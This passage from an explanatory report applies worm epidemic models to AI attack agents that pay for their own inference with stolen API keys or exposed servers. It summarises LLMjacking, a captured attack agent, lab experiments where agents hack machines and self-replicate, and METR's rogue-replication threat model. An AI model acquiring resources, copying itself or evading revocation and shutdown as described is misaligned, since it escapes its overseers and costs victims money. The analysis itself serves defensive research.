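# Can worm epidemiology forecast AI attack agents that run on stolen credentials?

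## What is an attack loop that pays for itself?

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and a set of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. Intruders can use agents too, and since 2024 thieves have been making other people pay for the computing that language models need. A self-financing loop combines these two practices. In this loop, an attack agent uses its own attacks to obtain the access that pays for its further inference (running a trained model to get output). Such a loop could continue without its maker's money, and it might multiply much as a computer worm does.

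### Who pays for inference

Each turn of an agent's cycle takes at least one call to the model, and often several. Commercial providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and agents use many of them. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, although going beyond 5 million helped only modestly.

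An API key is a secret string that lets software use a provider's service and tells the provider which account to charge. The provider checks the key, not who sends it, so anyone with a working copy can run up charges on the owner's account. Credentials for a cloud platform carry the same risk on a larger scale, because one account may give access to many paid services, including language models. Some organisations instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's service. They pay for the hardware and electricity, and if they leave the server open to the internet without a password, strangers can use it without a key.

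Someone always pays to run an attack loop. When attackers use a stranger's server or a stolen key, the victim pays, as researchers at the security company Symantec noted about an attack agent they had captured (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). The attackers also gain anonymity and avoid the account bans that a provider would impose for abuse.

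### From theft to resale

In May 2024, the cloud-security company Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking, after cryptojacking (mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines) and proxyjacking. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to reach the language models on a victim's account. Their software could check credentials against ten AI services. Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a relay that lets many users draw on a pool of accounts without seeing the credentials, and took this as evidence that the intruders meant to sell access.

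Brucato estimated that an intruder could cost a victim up to $46,080 a day by filling the quota for Anthropic's Claude 2 on Amazon's cloud in four regions at once. The estimate uses a quota of 500,000 tokens a minute and an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, which comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, in each region. This is a maximum calculated from list prices, and no victim in the article received such a bill. At the same price, the 5 million tokens that METR's test model could use productively would have cost $80 for one attempt at one task. Prices have changed since and differ widely between models, but an attacker who wants thousands of attempts still has a financial incentive to use someone else's account.

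Estimates of the most a victim could lose in a day rose quickly. In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* put the figure above $100,000 for the most advanced models. It reported motives ranging from free personal use to selling access to people whom a provider had banned or who lived in sanctioned countries. By 2025, according to Clark's *LLMjacking evolved* (2026), relays were brokering billions of stolen tokens in an industrial black market. Actual bills have since reached the estimated amounts. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, describes fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets for the credentials. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026), Google has seen more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day.

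### Four things that look alike

Stealing inference to resell it is not a self-financing loop. The thief may earn enough to buy inference legitimately, and the crime then pays for itself in a loose sense, but a person must first sell the stolen access to customers. How fast the business grows therefore depends on how many customers it finds.

A thief can also use stolen inference to run an attack tool. In June 2026, Sysdig caught such a tool sending hundreds of model calls per attack to someone else's exposed server. Clark reports that its developer had aimed it only at private practice targets. The tool used stolen inference but did not obtain any more. The agent that Symantec captured the same summer was closer to a self-sustaining loop, since its instructions covered both searching for exposed model servers and harvesting credentials. But Symantec's decoy server did not execute the agent's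 tools, so the capture is evidence of a design and leaves open whether the loop would have worked.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), application code and runtime environment. This definition does not require theft. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that in earlier self-replication experiments, the agent had access to the target machine from the start. If an agent copies itself onto a server its owner has rented, the owner pays for the replication.

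An attack loop pays for itself only if its attacks capture the access needed to run further attacks. A single agent can sustain this loop without copying itself, by replacing each key it loses with a newly stolen one.

Copying and self-financing can go together, as laboratory experiments have shown. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had an agent break into a machine and install a working copy of itself, which then attacked the next machine. In one test the chain passed through three targets on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help) that ran an open-weight model on the computers it took over. They conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra.

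Both experiments sustained the attack loop with captured hardware rather than stolen keys. The economics are much the same, but the defences differ. Guan and colleagues stress that a provider's refusals and rate limits can't reach a worm that needs no commercial platform. An agent that runs on stolen keys is still subject to these controls, and either the provider or the key's owner can cut it off through revocation, which means making the credential invalid.

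### Host, infection and recovery

An attack loop resembles an epidemic because its growth depends on how many new keys an agent captures with each stolen one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen key works for ten days and that an agent running on it captures a new working key every five days. Each key then leads to two more, those two lead to four, and the total grows for as long as there are keys to capture. If owners instead revoke their keys after four days, each key leads to only 0.8 new keys on average and the loop dies out, even though each attack works as well as before.

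Epidemiologists call the average number of new infections that one infection causes the reproduction number, R. An outbreak can grow if R is above 1, the epidemic threshold, and dies out if R is below it. In the attack loop, a host is an account or server that an attacker could exploit, and it becomes infected when an agent gains working use of it. It recovers when the owner revokes the key or closes the server, or when the provider blocks the account. If the owner changes the key but leaves the leak open, the host can be infected the same way again.

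At the threshold, a loop replaces every lost key with exactly one new key, so it finances itself indefinitely but never grows. Evidence that a loop is self-financing would therefore not establish that it is an epidemic.

Defensive measures play different roles in the comparison with disease. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists network segmentation, credential revocation, host isolation and patching as measures that still interrupt the spread of a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built. Revocation and isolation end existing infections, so they act as recovery. Patching is more like vaccination, and segmentation is more like keeping people apart, because it limits which other machines each machine can reach.

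Unlike measles, an agent on stolen keys depends on a supplier that can stop it. While the agents' keys come from the same provider, a single decision by that provider may end a large share of all infections in an afternoon. This violates the simplest epidemic models' assumption that infections are independent of one another.

### What counts as one infection?

The unit of infection for a disease is obviously a person, but for an attack loop it could be the machine, the key or the running agent, and the number of each can change separately. If a hundred agents share one stolen key, there is one infection counted by key, or a hundred counted by agent. When the owner revokes the key, the key count falls to zero. The agent count may also fall to zero, or it may stay at a hundred if the agents hold another key in reserve.

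In the worm experiment, the size of the outbreak depends on what is counted, even though the researchers could observe everything. Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and placed a running copy of itself on 20.4, so the outbreak's size could be given as either 23 or 20 machines. The paper reports the machines under control as 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. Dividing by the 31.3 vulnerabilities instead gives 73.8 per cent. All of these numbers are high because the researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine and installed no active defences.

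A count of inference sources would be lower still, because only machines with a suitable graphics processor could run the model. Copies on weaker devices sent their requests to those machines, and switched to another if one dropped out. Cleaning a machine that runs the model and cleaning a small connected device each lower the infection count by one, but they affect the worm quite differently.

An infected machine also does not always infect others. The largest model that Air and colleagues ran gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the attempts in which it did not refuse the task, but it produced a copy that answered requests in only 19 per cent (9 of 47). In a stricter version of the test, the agent also had to start the copy on its next attack, and the rate was 2 in 32. A forecaster who used the break-in rate as the rate of new infections would overstate the spread several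 times over.

The key is a good candidate for the unit in a loop that runs on stolen credentials, because revocation acts on keys and an owner or provider can date it. The drawback is that agents, not keys, carry out the attacks, and the number of agents one key supports depends on its spending limit and on how soon somebody notices the bill.

### METR's rogue replication

Concern that AI systems might acquire their own resources predates the attack tools of 2026. In July 2023 METR, then known as ARC Evals, proposed to study "autonomous replication and adaptation", the capacity of agents to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that the proposal did not require a system to steal its own weights. One of the proposal's sample tasks was to write an agent that called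 OpenAI's models through the API, and such an agent would have to pay for its use of the models.

METR's rogue replication threat model followed in 2024. Air and colleagues credit it with establishing autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. It was an early public account of the problem and is now mainly of historical interest. It focused on a system operating independently of humans, whereas a criminal may well start the loop described here and profit from it. AI companies have also given autonomous replication lower priority. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then only as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

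METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max defined rogue replication as an AI system's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to keep others from shutting it down. METR judged this very unlikely for agents that OpenAI might develop over the following six months. It reasoned that an agent hiding from fraud-prevention teams and the police needs to be far more reliable than one that only has to do well on a benchmark. METR also projected these agents' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. It expected the time horizon to stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low for the threat.

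METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines a narrower question, whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. In September, METR's president testified about AI agent incidents to a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

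METR's projection of time horizons ran only to April 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from evaluations of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. This improvement weakens one of METR's two reasons for calling rogue replication very unlikely, which was that it expected time horizons to stay too short. It does not weaken the other reason, because a software task with a checkable answer has no fraud team trying to take the agent's resources away.

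## How do epidemic models describe a worm?

An epidemic model sorts a population into a few states, such as susceptible and infected, and gives the rates at which members move between them. For a worm, the members are usually computers. The basic models track only the number of computers in each state, not which computer infected which. These totals are enough to calculate when an outbreak grows, how large it gets, and how much faster infections would have to be removed to stop it.

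### Growth without removal

The SI model has two states. Of N vulnerable machines, S are susceptible and I are infected, and an infected machine stays infected for good. The infection rate β is the rate at which one infected machine infects one particular susceptible machine. There are S × I such pairs, so the number of infected machines changes over time as

dI/dt = βSI = βI(N − I)

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, start from this equation to study Code Red, a worm that spread among Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Because β refers to a single pair of machines, it is usually a very small number. The product k = βN is easier to interpret. It is the transmission rate: the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were still susceptible. With i for the infected fraction I/N, the equation becomes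 di/dt = ki(1 − i), and its solution is

i(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

where T is the time at which half the machines are infected. This is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. At first almost every machine is susceptible, and the number of infections grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/k days. Later the worm keeps reaching machines that it already holds, and growth slows down.

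Suppose a hypothetical worm starts on 10 of 10,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine infects a new one every five days (k = 0.2 per day). The number of infections at first doubles every three and a half days. The worm holds half the machines after about 35 days and 99 per cent after about 58. The SI model has no threshold because infected machines never recover, so a worm that spread a hundred times more slowly would take a hundred times as long but still infect as many machines.

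### Removal and the threshold

In 1927 Kermack and McKendrick published the epidemic model that added removal. Let γ be the removal rate, meaning the fraction of infected machines that stop being infectious per day, so that an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. In the SIR model, removed machines are immune. Let Z be their number (most papers write R, which would clash with the reproduction number). Then

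dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dZ/dt = γI

In the SIS model, a cleaned machine becomes susceptible again at once, so there is no removed group and a single equation is enough:

dI/dt = βI(N − I) − γI

Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues compare SIS to flu and SIR to mumps in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*. A worm could follow either model, depending on how owners clean their infected machines. Zou and colleagues reject SIS for a single worm because a patched machine is usually immune to that worm. But they also note that rebooting a server cleared Code Red and left the server open to reinfection.

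The threshold comes from the second SIR equation, which can also be written as

dI/dt = (βS − γ)I

The number of infected machines rises if βS is greater than γ and falls if it is smaller. At the start nearly all machines are susceptible, so S is close to N, and the condition for growth is that βN/γ is greater than 1. This ratio is R0:

R0 = βN/γ = k/γ = transmission rate ÷ removal rate

Counting infections gives the same result. A newly infected machine infects k others per day for an average of 1/γ days, so it infects k/γ machines in all.

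As the outbreak uses up susceptible machines, the reproduction number falls to R = R0 × S/N. In the SIR model, R reaches 1 when S has dropped to N/R0, and the outbreak then shrinks. Patching machines before a worm arrives also lowers S, and if fewer than γ/β machines are susceptible at the start, there can be no outbreak.

A worm's early growth rate is the difference k − γ, while R0 is the ratio k/γ, so R0 does not measure speed, and worms that grow equally fast can have very different values of it. For example, a worm with k = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 per day and one with k = 1.1 and γ = 1 both grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. Both double about every seven days, so their early case counts would look identical. But the first has an R0 of 2, so defenders would have to double the removal rate to stop it, while the second has an R0 of 1.1 and would need only a 10 per cent increase. To tell them apart,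 a forecaster needs the generation interval, the time between one infection and the infections it causes. In these models it averages 1/γ, which is ten days for the first worm and one day for the second.

### One worm above the threshold and below it

The invented worm starts with 10 infections among 10,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine causes a new infection every five days. If an infection lasts ten days on average, γ = 0.1 and R0 = 2, as in the earlier example of stolen keys. With these values, about 200 machines are infected after 30 days. If cleaned machines are immune, the number infected at one time peaks at a little over 1,500, when half the machines are still susceptible. The machines infected at the peak go on to infect others, so the outbreak reaches about 80 per cent of all machines before it ends. If cleaned machines can catch the worm again, the outbreak levels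 off at N(1 − 1/R0), or 5,000 infected machines.

With cleaning after four days on average, γ is 0.25 and R0 is 0.8. The number of infected machines halves every 14 days. About two are infected after 30 days, and by the time the worm dies out it has infected about 50, including the first 10. Whether cleaned machines are immune hardly matters, because the worm infects a negligible share of the susceptible machines.

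Researchers at IBM were among the first to apply this reasoning to computers. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) call the two rates the birth rate and the death rate of a virus. They simulated a virus on 100 machines, with rates above and below the threshold. When the birth rate was five times the death rate, the virus spread and then levelled off. When it was 10 per cent below the death rate, the virus infected a few machines and disappeared. Kephart and White had already concluded in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) that many real viruses were below the threshold, which partly explained why only a small fraction of known viruses ever turned up in incidents.

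### Countermeasures and congestion

The SIR model has two shortcomings when it comes to a fast internet worm. Owners patch machines that the worm has not yet reached, whereas SIR removes only infected ones. And the worm's own traffic can overload routers, which slows its spread. Zou and colleagues add both effects in what they call the two-factor model. Let Q be the number of machines that became immune without ever being infected, and J the number infected so far, whether or not they still are (J = I + Z). The equations are

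dS/dt = −β(t)SI − dQ/dt

dI/dt = β(t)SI − γI

dQ/dt = μSJ

β(t) = β0(1 − I/N)^η

The third equation describes patching. Its rate depends on a constant μ, the number of machines left to patch and the number of victims so far. The number of victims matters because people act when they hear of others who were hit, so awareness spreads much like an infection. In the last equation, β0 is the initial infection rate, and the exponent η sets how strongly congestion lowers it. Zou and colleagues use η = 3, so when a fifth of all machines are infected, the infection rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half its initial value. With η, γ and μ set to zero, the model turns back into SI.

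Zou and colleagues' numerical example has a million machines, one initial infection, β0N = 0.8 and γ = 0.05 per unit of time, which gives an R0 of 16. The number of infected machines peaks at time 29, and growth in the total number of victims slows after about half the machines have been infected. They chose the parameters so the curves would match Code Red's, and they say finding such values in advance needs further research.

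Neither factor changes the threshold for a new worm. When there are almost no victims, μSJ and the congestion term are negligible, so the condition for growth is still β0N/γ > 1. A response that grows with the number of victims can make an outbreak much smaller, but it comes too late to prevent the take-off. Defenders can prevent it only if the removal rate is already high, or susceptible machines are already few, before anyone notices the worm.

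### When machines can reach only some others

Code Red picked internet addresses at random, so any infected server could attack any other. Many infections can reach only certain targets. An email virus reaches the people in its victim's address book, and an intruder inside a company reaches the machines that the first compromised machine can connect to. Modellers describe this as a network in which a link joins two machines if one can infect the other. The infection rate β then applies to each link.

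Kephart and White's 1991 model still treats the machines as roughly alike. If machines have d links on average, an infected machine infects βd others per day at first, so the condition for growth is βd/γ > 1 instead of βN/γ > 1. White and colleagues found that growth can be slow even above the threshold if people share software only locally. The virus soon runs out of uninfected neighbours, so the number of infections may rise roughly linearly instead of exponentially.

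The average number of links is a poor guide when a few machines have far more links than the rest. A well-connected machine, or hub, is more likely to catch the worm and also passes it on to more machines. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues solved this problem for networks of any shape, first in a conference paper in 2003 and then in the fuller version of 2008. They describe the network by its adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 wherever two machines have a link and a 0 everywhere else. Let p be the list of each machine's probability of being infected. While these probabilities are small, one short time step changes them approximately as follows:

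new p = (1 − γ)p + βAp

The first term covers machines that were infected and remain so, and the second covers infections arriving over the links. If the same step is repeated many times, the infection settles into a fixed pattern across the network, with the highest probabilities at and around the hubs. From then on, multiplying by A simply multiplies the whole pattern by a constant, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, λ1. Each step therefore multiplies the infection by 1 − γ + βλ1, which is below 1 exactly when

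β/γ < 1/λ1

So λ1 takes the place of the average number of links. If every machine can reach every other, λ1 is N − 1 and the condition is practically the same as in the SIR model. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) still uses this definition of the threshold. According to *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025), λ1 cannot exceed the number of links of the best-connected machine, which suggests why hubs make an epidemic easier to sustain.

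Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the formula in simulations on several networks, including a map of links between the separately run networks that make up the internet. They infected every node at the start and ran each simulation 100 times. Infections died out below the predicted threshold and survived above it. The table compares λ1 with the average number of links per node for four of their networks. The last column shows how much a forecaster would overestimate the spreading rate that the network can withstand by using the average instead of λ1.

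| Network | Nodes | Average links per node | λ1 | λ1 ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 256 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| Artificial network with hubs | 3,000 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Internet map | 11,461 | 5.7 | 75.2 | 13 |
| Star (one hub, 10,000 others) | 10,001 | 2.0 | 100 | 50 |

The average number of connections is a good enough guide on the random network, but on the internet map a worm could spread with a thirteenth of the infection rate that the average suggests it needs.

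Very large networks with hubs can have no threshold. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied SIS infections on scale-free networks, where a few nodes have vastly more links than is typical and larger networks have ever larger hubs. In simulations with up to 8.5 million nodes, they found that an infection could persist at any spreading rate if the network was large enough, though at a very low level. For networks in which each new node arrives with three links, their approximate formula puts the infected share at 2e^(−1/(3β/γ)). About 7 per cent of nodes are infected at any time when β/γ = 0.1, but only about a quarter of 1 per cent when β/γ = 0.05, so halving the spreading rate makes the infection almost 30 times rarer.

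Berger, Borgs and colleagues later proved a related result in *On the Spread of Viruses on the Internet* for networks that grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. On these networks, a virus with any positive spreading rate has some chance of becoming epidemic. At low spreading rates, that chance is far smaller when the virus starts at a typical node than when averaged over all starting nodes. Real networks are finite, so λ1 is finite and a threshold always exists, but large enough hubs may make it too low to be of practical use.

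Most of these results concern SIS. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the eigenvalue threshold to SIR and many other models, with a constant that depends on the model. But when removed machines stay immune, crossing this threshold doesn't guarantee a large outbreak. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, gives the example of a ring, where each machine has two neighbours and λ1 is 2. If an infected machine has an 80 per cent chance of infecting each neighbour before it is removed, the product of this chance and λ1 is 1.6, well above the threshold of 1. But the worm can spread in only two directions, and it stops in each the first time it fails to infect the next machine. On a long ring, it reaches nine machines on average. For SIR, the threshold therefore gives good evidence that a network below it is safe, but weaker evidence that one above it is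 in danger.

Even below the threshold, the number of machines a worm infects can depend heavily on where it starts. On the star from the table, an SIR worm with a 0.8 per cent chance of infecting each neighbour is below the threshold, because that chance multiplied by λ1 is 0.8. By the formulas of Draief and colleagues, this worm infects an average of 81 machines if it starts at the hub and fewer than two if it starts anywhere else.

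Defenders can also use the eigenvalue to choose which machines to protect. Chakrabarti and colleagues recommend immunising the machine whose removal lowers λ1 the most, which is not always the one with the most links. In their example, a single machine with few links joins two tightly connected groups. Immunising it lowers λ1 about twice as much as immunising any of the group members they compared. The reduction is still less than 0.5 per cent, so protecting one machine in that network would barely change the threshold.

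### The first few infections

All the equations so far treat the number of infections as a smooth quantity, which works for thousands of infected machines but not for a few. Zou and colleagues ran their million-machine simulation 100 times, and the results never differed by more than 0.23 per cent of the population. But they started each run with ten infections, and early on every copy of the worm took almost the same time to find its next target, which left little room for chance. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi point out that the smooth equations describe only the average, and that early outbreaks can vary widely around it.

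Some epidemic models treat a worm's spread as a branching process. The first infected machine is generation zero, the machines it infects are generation one, and so on. Each infected machine causes a random number of new infections, independently of the others and with the same probabilities. The average number is called R. If R is 1 or less, the outbreak is certain to die out eventually. If R is greater than 1, it may die out or take off.

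The chance of extinction is easy to work out for the invented worm with R0 = 2. While there is a single infected machine, the next event is either its removal, at rate 0.1, or a new infection, at rate 0.2. Removal comes first with probability 1/3 and ends the outbreak. With probability 2/3 there are two infected machines instead, and both of their chains have to die out separately. If x is the chance that the chain from one machine dies out, then

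x = 1/3 + (2/3)x²

The smaller solution, x = 1/2, is the right one. In general, x is 1/R0. A worm that would go on to infect 80 per cent of all machines fails half the time if it starts from one machine, and about once in a thousand times if it starts from ten. One failed release is therefore weak evidence that a worm is below the threshold.

This result depends on how much the length of infections varies. In the model that Draief and colleagues use, every infection lasts equally long, and the chance z that an outbreak from one machine takes off is the positive solution of

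z + e^(−R0 × z) = 1

For R0 = 2 this gives 80 per cent instead of 50, because no infection ends unusually early. z is also the share of machines that the outbreak reaches if it takes off.

Below the threshold, the useful quantity is the expected size of the outbreak. One initial infection, or seed, causes R infections on average, those cause R² more, and so on. The expected total, counting the seed, is

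1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This comes to two infections per seed at R = 0.5, five at R = 0.8, ten at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95, so a small error in R matters much more near the threshold than far below it. Draief and colleagues prove that 1/(1 − R0) is an upper limit on the average for any network in which all machines have the same number of links. The limit is higher on other networks, such as the star.

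Few outbreaks are close to the average size. For the invented worm at R = 0.8, 56 per cent of seeds infect nothing else, while about one in ten leads to more than ten infections in total. A defender who sees only the largest clusters could easily mistake them for the start of an epidemic. Steady reseeding can be just as misleading. If someone releases ten new copies of this worm every day, new infections settle at 50 a day for as long as the releases continue, even though R stays below 1.

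At exactly R = 1, each infection causes one new infection on average, but chance variation eventually ends the chain. Chance would eventually end even an SIS outbreak far above the threshold, since all machines could happen to be clean at the same moment. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that this might take as long as the age of the universe.

Sellke and colleagues use the branching process to derive a defence, which is to limit how many addresses each infected machine can try. If a worm tries internet addresses at random and a fraction f of all addresses belong to vulnerable machines, an infected machine that is stopped after M attempts infects Mf others on average. The worm is certain to die out if M is no more than 1/f. For Code Red, with about 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, the limit is 11,930 attempts per machine. They calculate that a limit of 10,000 gives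 a 99 per cent probability that the worm infects fewer than 360 machines. Because the formula doesn't include the speed of the attempts, the limit stops slow and fast worms equally well, whereas cleaning machines after a certain number of days gives a faster worm more chances to spread.

### What the equations take for granted

The basic SI, SIR and SIS models assume even mixing, meaning every infected machine is equally likely to infect every susceptible one. Network models relax this assumption, but they require the modeler to know the network. They also treat the network as fixed during the outbreak and usually give every link the same infection rate.

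A second assumption is that the rates are constant. The two-factor model lets the infection rate fall with congestion, but only according to a formula chosen in advance. Zou and colleagues warn that no such model can predict a stop or restart that the worm's author has programmed. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC after its first day because it was programmed to, and only people who had read its code could have predicted that.

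A constant removal rate also implies that an infection is as likely to end on its fiftieth day, if it lasts that long, as on its first. Real infections differ, and R depends on their mean length, which a few long ones can dominate. Suppose that nine out of ten infections end after one day and the tenth lasts 91 days. The mean is still ten days, so the invented worm still has an R0 of 2, even though defenders clean most machines within a day. If they cut the long infection from 91 days to 21, the mean falls to three days and R0 to 0.6. Cleaning the other nine machines twice as fast instead would lower R0 only to 1.9.

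The models also assume that infections end independently of one another, so a constant γ cannot describe a network operator blocking 90 per cent of a worm's machines in a single day. One such block also leaves R unchanged, unless it makes the remaining machines harder to infect or quicker to clean. With R0 = 2 and a doubling time of seven days, the invented worm would return to its old size in about 23 days. If the operator repeated the block every 20 days, the worm would be about a quarter smaller after each cycle and would eventually die out, even though it would grow between blocks.

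## How well did these models fit past worms and botnets?

Epidemic models have described past worms well, but their fitted rates are often hard to interpret, and researchers have seldom tested them as forecasts. A model can describe an outbreak by closely matching the data afterward, but it explains the outbreak only if its rates reflect something real, such as the number of vulnerable machines. A forecast has to be made before the data arrive.

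### Code Red

On 19 July 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 internet addresses in less than 14 hours. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted them mainly by monitoring a network that covered one in every 256 internet addresses and contained no vulnerable machines. Ordinary traffic rarely goes to unused addresses, but a worm that picks targets at random soon tries some of them, so the researchers could record when each infected machine first contacted the network. At the peak, they saw 2,000 newly infected machines a minute.

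Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the SI model to the same outbreak, using hourly counts of the worm's connection attempts, or probes, at a single organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. They preferred probes to a count of infected addresses, which lags behind the real outbreak because a new copy of the worm takes a while to reach any particular site. The best fit had a transmission rate of 1.8 per hour, so infections at first doubled every 23 minutes. They considered this a reasonable first approximation, although the model ignores patching, machines that owners switch off at night, and spread behind firewalls.

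The fit was worse near the top of the curve. Moore and colleagues found exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, as the SI model predicts, but their later counts departed from it. They attributed this to the worm's programmed stop at midnight and to owners repairing or isolating machines during the day. In the two-factor model, congestion also accounts for part of the slowdown. These explanations are hard to test against the data because a campus router began to block the worm's traffic at 16:30, and the researchers had to use a less complete source just as growth was slowing.

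For a worm that picks addresses at random, the transmission rate can be calculated without looking at the curve, by multiplying the rate at which an infected machine sends probes by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes per second. With 359,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, this gives 3.3 new infections per hour per infected machine, almost twice the fitted rate. A forecaster who somehow knew the probe rate and the number of vulnerable machines in advance would have expected infections to double every 13 minutes instead of every 23.

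Code Red spread again on 1 August, but the fitted rate was only 0.7 per hour. Since the program had not changed, Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40 per cent of July's. Measurements by Moore and colleagues suggest a much smaller drop. They counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77 per cent of July's total. They also tested 10,000 randomly chosen July victims every day and found that owners had patched only 32 per cent by the start of August. The patched share rose to 64 per cent after the worm came back.

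Several things could explain the gap. Some internet providers blocked web traffic, which protects machines without patching them. Many victims seem to have been office computers that people switched off in the evening, and the August outbreak began in the American evening, whereas July's began in the early morning. The address counts may also be too high, because a machine can get a new address each time it connects. Between 2 and 16 August, the researchers saw two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. The SI curve fitted both outbreaks, but we can't tell from the fitted rate alone whether there were fewer vulnerable servers or each infected machine was reaching fewer of them.

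### Stops and starts that no rate predicts

Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC. Only a few infected machines stopped scanning during the day before, and most of the rest stopped in the last hour. A removal rate estimated from the infection counts that afternoon would therefore have been close to zero. Machines with wrong clocks kept spreading the worm until 1 August, when it was programmed to start again.

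The program also determined when the epidemic began. In the first version, which appeared on 12 July, every copy probed the same lists of supposedly random addresses. New copies mostly tried machines that earlier ones had already probed, so the number of infections grew linearly and stayed small. A corrected version came out a week later and caused the epidemic within a day. Both versions attacked the same flaw in the same servers, so a model fitted to the first week's infections would not have predicted the epidemic.

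WannaCry, a worm that spread ransomware in May 2017, shows how an outsider can end an outbreak. Each new copy first tried to contact an unregistered web domain and shut itself down if it got an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the domain on the first day of the outbreak, and copies that could reach it then stopped spreading. Nobody could have predicted this from a removal rate estimated over the preceding hours.

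### Slammer

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines were infected within 10 minutes. The same six researchers published a fuller analysis, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003). They fitted the SI model to about a minute of probe counts from a project that pools intrusion reports, and the curve matched extremely well until the probe rate abruptly levelled off.

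The Slammer researchers reported a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, but their fitted rate of 6.7 per minute implies 6.2 seconds. Even a fit that looks nearly perfect therefore left the speed of growth uncertain by about a third. The doubling time of the slower Code Red worm is at least as uncertain. The same researchers put it at 37 minutes, but Staniford and colleagues' fitted rate implies 23 minutes.

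Slammer's growth rate is easier to explain than Code Red's. In the early phase, an infected server sent about 4,000 probes per second on average. At that rate, 75,000 vulnerable machines would give a doubling time of 10 seconds. The researchers regard 75,000 as a minimum, and about 87,000 machines would give the observed 8.5 seconds.

Code Red had to wait for replies from its targets, but Slammer sent its whole attack in one small packet, so only network capacity limited how fast it could spread. After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes per second, and many connections were full. Slammer's growth then levelled off because new infections had to share capacity with existing ones.

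A forecast that ignored network congestion would have predicted that Slammer would spread much faster than it did. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) simulated a Slammer-like worm without congestion, and it infected most vulnerable machines within three minutes. The real worm took about ten minutes to infect 90 per cent. To predict the slowdown, a forecaster would have needed to know the spare capacity of thousands of separate networks, and counts of early infections don't include that information.

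Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. Conditions were ideal for filtering, because the worm was easy to recognise and used a port that few critical services needed. The filters reduced the load on networks but did not limit the spread, because even the earliest came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

### Conficker's six-year decline

Conficker, a Windows worm whose botnet held an estimated nine million machines at its peak, took years to decline. Defenders registered the domain names that infected machines contacted for instructions and directed them to their own server, called a sinkhole. This cut off the worm's creators, but it didn't clean the machines or stop them from infecting others. The sinkhole also produced an unusually long record, from February 2009 to September 2014.

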